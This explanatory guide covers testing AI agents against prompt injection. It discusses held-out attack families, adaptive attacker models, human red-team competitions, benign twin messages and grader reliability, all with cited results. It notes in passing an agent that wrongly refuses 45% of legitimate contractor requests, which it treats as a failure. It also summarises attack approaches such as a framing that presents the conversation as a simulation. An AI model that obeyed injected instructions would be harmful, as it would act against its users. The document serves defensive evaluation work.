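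Searching for identical wording misses test examples that paraphrase the training data. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) compares each test source with the training data by looking for shared runs of 13 consecutive word fragments and by measuring similarity in meaning. AdvBench, one of the test sources, had little overlap in wording, but about 15% of it closely paraphrased something in the training data.

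*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports that removing near-duplicates lowered malware classifiers' accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points on four collections with substantial overlap, but made no measurable difference on two collections with little or none. Removing duplicates can also eliminate a small malware family from the test, so the developer should check how many examples of each family remain.

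In a leave-one-family-out test, the developer trains the agent on all attack families except one, tests it on the missing family, and repeats this for each family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this test to a detector of attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms.

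That result is impressive, but the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise that pool. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this kind of shortcut can matter. Of its 17 collections of text, six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a detector could often get the right answer by recognising the source. The AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text, was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same collections and 0.912 when the test collection was left out of training. A developer who holds out a family of attacks should therefore hold out its sources too.

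An average over attack families can hide failures on some of them. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran 143,745 queries that combined 37 applications, 185 planted tasks and 21 ways of introducing those tasks. One filter stopped nearly all attacks for most of the introductions but missed more than 70% for four of them.

Attack success also depended on the setting. On an undefended Llama 3 model, attacks succeeded 32.0% of the time in applications based on real products and 11.9% in simple laboratory tasks. After SecAlign training, the rates fell to 10.2% and 0.4%, a proportionally much larger gap. Cui and colleagues think laboratory tasks are easier to defend because they are narrow, so a planted request stands out. The models were small and the attacks did not adapt, but the results suggest that developers should hold out kinds of work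 for testing, as well as kinds of attack. Simple attack instructions also succeeded more often than elaborate ones on the undefended model (39.7% versus 24.6%), so a held-out family of attacks does not need to be sophisticated.

If a benchmark is narrow, an attack family held out from it may be similar to the attacks that remain. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) identify nine dimensions along which prompt injections differ and find that most of the nine benchmarks they examined cover only a small part of the possible range.

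A less drastic test keeps the same family of attacks but changes their parts. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies injections that take effect only when a certain condition is met. Its detector was trained on attacks built from 70% of the available wordings, conditions and goals, then tested on attacks built only from the other 30%. It caught 88.0% of them and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless documents. Its score was almost perfect in an easier test without surrounding text, but the paper warns that such a score cannot show whether the detector learned a general rule or a shortcut.

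Agents need separate tests for different tools and languages. Gemini 2.5 resisted attacks through email better than attacks through a calendar tool that was not in its training. In a study by He and colleagues, some models did much worse against English scams than Chinese ones.

The test by date requires attacks newer than both the underlying language model's training data and the developer's own attack collection. *Gate AI* (2026) states that popular public collections of injections are almost certainly in the data used to train modern models, and proposes testing on attacks created afterwards. The developer can track the results month by month, as malware researchers do with the area under time metric.

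### Fresh attackers and unrelated ones

Even a well-divided collection contains only attacks that somebody wrote without seeing how this agent responds. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026), language models attack other language models and learn from their replies. In one of the 21 scenarios, the target decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes an author's response to the reviewers. The attacker wins if the target accepts a paper that should have been rejected.

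The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees all earlier replies, while the target starts each round with no memory of the previous ones. Three models each played both roles, with five contests for each pairing and scenario, 945 in total. The table shows how often the attacker had won by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
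| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A developer who counted only the first round would have concluded that two of the models were perfectly secure. The conference abstract gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, which Jain and colleagues later revised. The models produced text and had no real tools, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

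The attackers' success came from learning as well as from extra tries. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, all attackers had 15 tries. Those that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none.

In another experiment, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the target forgot previous attempts and 31.5% when it remembered them. Developers should therefore test an agent with the memory it will have in real use.

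The choice of attacker can change the result just as much. As the attacker, GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 in 2.9% of contests, while Opus 4.6 beat another copy of itself in 14.3%. Using all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful messages as using the best one alone, but took three times as many contests.

An attacker unrelated to the one used in training should have a different underlying model and a different way of searching for attacks. This is especially important if the training attacker also supplies the test, as GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6.

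### How to read zero successes and repeated tries

Suppose an agent resists all 300 attacks in a test. If each attack independently has a chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a quick estimate of this limit.

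A 1% attack success rate may still be too high, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on 300 attacks even if a persistent attacker would usually beat it.

Both calculations assume that the tries are independent. If the 300 attacks are 30 originals, each reworded ten times, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 attacks would, and the upper limit would then be nearer 10% than 1%. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so testing with forged bank notices, however many, can't establish how often the agent would give an access key to someone posing as a contractor.

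The assumption also fails when the attacker learns. Across all three targets in *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers won 0.3% of contests in the first round. If every round had carried the same independent chance, they would have won about 4.7% within 15 rounds, but they won 11.4%. Attackers can learn from a failed attempt what to change, which makes the next one more likely to succeed.

Assuming that attacks succeed at the same rate on every target can also make an agent look too weak, because some targets are much harder than others. In CAISI's test, at least one of 25 tries succeeded 80% of the time. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, that figure would have been almost 100%.

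A developer should measure the attackers' success rate after different numbers of rounds and plot the results. After ten rounds in *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers had beaten Opus slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but after 15 they had beaten GPT-5.4 more often. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how the ranking of two agents can depend on when a test stops. A curve that levels off suggests that this attacker has found most of the weaknesses it can. If the curve is still rising, as the overall curve was after 15 rounds, the attacker would probably find more weaknesses with more rounds.

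### What human testers add

The competition CAISI described in its blog gives the best recent evidence of the attacks people can find. Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded.

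The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37. Judging by the per-attempt rate, a single careless attack on Opus would almost certainly fail, but the number of scenarios with a working attack is more relevant to a company that many skilled people might target.

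Successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were still far from finding all the models' weaknesses. Participants had an easier task than most real attackers, because they could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause.

A few participants provided much of the competition's value. One participant's template presented the conversation as a simulation, and with small changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that hired five testers might well have missed it, which is a good reason to use a public competition, or at least to recruit testers with different backgrounds.

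The competition hid the models' names from participants. For a stricter test, a developer should tell testers how the agent was trained, which attacks it has seen and which requests it tends to refuse.

### Retesting after an update

Developers often check an update by replaying attacks that worked on the old version. This can make the update look better than it is, because many attacks work only some of the time. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times each on the same models, and only 67.2% of the replays succeeded. A developer who saw that figure after an update might think the update had stopped a third of the attacks, even if it had changed nothing. Replaying the attacks on both versions and comparing the results solves this problem.

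Replayed attacks are also a poor test of a different model. The same 62 attacks succeeded only 11.8% of the time on models other than their original target. Attacks that have beaten strong models are more useful. In the competition, attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of those collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Even so, the developer needs a fresh attacker for each version, because replaying old attacks cannot reveal new weaknesses.

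Results should be reported separately for each family of attack, because the overall success rate can fall even when some attacks work as often as before. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the target agents' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Attacks that claimed false authority stopped working in two scenarios, but attempts to obtain another user's password succeeded just as often as before.

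Every retest should include old attacks because an agent can lose resistance it once had, as Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter did when spammers went back to their earlier words.

### Benign twins

A benign twin is a legitimate message that resembles an attack as closely as possible. If an agent refuses both, it has learned to react to something they share.

One way to make harmless twins is to remove the attack. LLMail-Inject, a collection of attacks on an email assistant, has no harmless emails for comparison. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes using a language model to rewrite each email without the planted command, keeping the rest. These twins show whether a detector is reacting to the surrounding text, but they are fairly easy to recognise as harmless because the suspicious part is gone.

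Another kind of test keeps the suspicious features of an attack but removes the harmful intent. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. A detector that only looks for those words would wrongly flag these prompts as attacks.

The hardest twins have exactly the same wording as the attack. Chang and colleagues note that an instruction can be an attack in one context and a legitimate request in another, depending on what the user wants and what the system allows. The developer could put the same contractor's email in two simulated inboxes, one where the company's records confirm the sender's identity and right to the access key, and one where they don't. An agent can pass both tests only by checking the records.

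Tests on ordinary requests can't replace tests on harmless requests that resemble attacks. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran to find better attack and defence systems, the median team's defender gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary requests on the first try, and defenders' security was almost uncorrelated with their usefulness on these requests. These results are encouraging, but few of the requests were likely to resemble attacks. Li and colleagues found that adding a single word common in attacks could raise the rate of false refusals by up to 50%, an effect that a test on ordinary requests could easily miss.

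### Checking the automatic grader

Most of these tests need software to decide whether each attack succeeded, and small changes in its rules can change the conclusion. The main grader in *Adaptive Adversaries* counted 108 successful attacks out of 945. A broader grader, which searched the whole reply for protected information, counted 152.

| Model under attack | Main grader | Broader grader |
|---|---|---|
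| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% | 22.2% |

Opus looks slightly safer than GPT-5.4 with one grader and less safe with the other, but both graders have flaws. The broader one sometimes counts it as a leak when a model repeats information the attacker already had. The main one ignores text that looks like a refusal, and in one scenario its pattern for recognising refusals matched part of the protected email address, so it could miss a real leak.

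Wherever possible, graders should examine what the agent did, as He and colleagues' grader did. Dziemian and colleagues used software to check the agent's actions in most scenarios and a language model to judge whether its reply hid the attack.

Before a test, the developer can run the grader on conversations with known outcomes. Afterwards, someone should read a random sample of the results, including attacks the grader marked as failed. Checking only the attacks marked as successful would remove false alarms but leave missed attacks uncounted.

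### One agent through the whole protocol

Suppose a company trains the email agent from the first section on forged bank notices, urgent demands and offers of a reward. All figures in this example are invented. In the original test, the agent obeys 3 of 1,000 attacks. The company then applies the protocol, training a separate version of the agent for each attack family, tool or language that it leaves out of training.

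| Test | Attacks obeyed before training | Attacks obeyed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 1,000 messages | 41% | 0.3% |
| After removing near-duplicates, 400 messages | 42% | 0.75% |
| Reward offers, held out | 38% | 2% |
| Messages in German, held out | 40% | 1% |
| Calendar invitations, held out | 43% | 29% |
| Attacks from six months later | 44% | 7% |

Removing duplicates leaves the same three failures among fewer messages, so the true failure rate for this kind of attack could be nearly 2%. That is higher than it appeared from the original score, but still far below the untrained agent's rate.

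The agent copes well with an unfamiliar attack family and an unfamiliar language, so it has learned more than particular phrases. The main warning is that training without calendar attacks cut their success rate only from 43% to 29%, which suggests that most of the resistance depends on the attack arriving by email. Adding thousands more emails to the training data would probably not help, but adding attacks that arrive through other tools might.

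The company next freezes the agent and runs three attackers in 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios each attacker wins.

| Attacker | Within 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from training, unchanged | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Fresh attacker of the same design, trained on the finished agent | 3% | 13% | 30% |
| Unrelated attacker | 5% | 31% | 66% |

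The fresh attacker wins ten times as many scenarios as the old attacker, so the agent has weaknesses that the old attacker had not learned to exploit. The old attacker has almost stopped finding new successes, which might have led the company to think the agent was secure.

The unrelated attacker does even better. It may be stronger, so the company tries both new attackers on the untrained agent. They win 61% and 63% of scenarios within three tries, which suggests that they are about equally strong. Allowing 100 tries would not show which is stronger, because both would win nearly every time. The unrelated attacker probably does better because the trained agent partly recognises how the training attacker writes.

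Ten human testers then study how the company trained the agent and beat it in 31 of 40 scenarios. In 24 of the 31, they present the request as the next step in a real project, the way the false contractor did. Most of the attacks that succeeded six months later also took this approach, so the company now knows that its training data is missing this family of attacks.

Adding 2,000 scams of this kind to the agent's training cuts their success rate from 58% to 3%, but three other results are worrying. Reward offers, which had almost stopped working on the released agent, now succeed 9% of the time. The unrelated attacker still succeeds in 61% of scenarios within 100 tries. The agent also refuses 45% of requests from real contractors, up from 4%.

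The agent's results on the twins show that it has learned to distrust any mention of a project rather than to check who is asking. The company should train the agent on pairs of identical messages from real and false contractors, reward it for consulting the records, and include the old reward offers again. It should then repeat the tests with a new attacker and new human testers.

The company could truthfully advertise that the agent resisted 99.7% of attacks in its original test. Customers would learn much more if the company reported that an unrelated attacker with 100 tries succeeded in 61 of 100 scenarios after the latest update, and included the date and how often the agent refused honest requests.

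### Cost, comparisons and published tests

The automated attacks need not be too expensive for a small developer. The 945 contests in *Adaptive Adversaries* used an estimated 110 million tokens, which would cost about $550 at an assumed $5 per million. They took about 104 hours of running time in total, but a developer could finish sooner by running many at once. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes for roughly 272,000 attempts, or about 15 cents each, excluding the cost of the organisers' work.

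Retraining is likely to be the largest expense, because a leave-one-family-out test of ten families requires training ten versions of the agent. A developer can reduce this expense by holding out only the two or three families that differ most from the rest, or by testing the training method on a smaller model first. The developer can still train the released agent on every family, and use the test results to estimate how well the same method would prepare it for a new one.

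The results are also hard to compare between developers. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many claims about which system is safer rest on success rates that measure different things. Using the same attackers, scenarios, budget and grader removes some of the differences, but a single ranking may still mean little because the order can change between scenarios. When Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with more contests, attackers obtained another user's password from Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. In the conference scenario, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. For a customer, the result from the scenario closest to the intended use is probably more useful than an overall ranking.

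Developers can avoid most of this problem by comparing their own agent before and after training, because they can keep everything else the same. This comparison also shows whether the training worked.

The last objection is that any published test will end up in the training data of later models. Improvement on an old test can still be meaningful. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes training two older models directly on the public HarmBench requests. Attack success fell by an average of 27.9% on HarmBench and by 26.1% on a new set with different requests, so the models had learned more than the published examples. But the new set differed in what attackers asked for, so the result provides little evidence about new ways of deceiving a model.

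Test designers can publish the scenarios and keep the attacks private. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. They offer to run the full set for other researchers and plan new competitions every quarter. They also gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. This should help the companies improve their defences, but it makes the same attacks less useful for testing the next version. Publishing *Adaptive Adversaries* reduces its usefulness less, because its attackers write new messages for every contest, though a developer could still train an agent on its 21 scenarios. An independent tester could prevent that by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them once a developer has seen the results.
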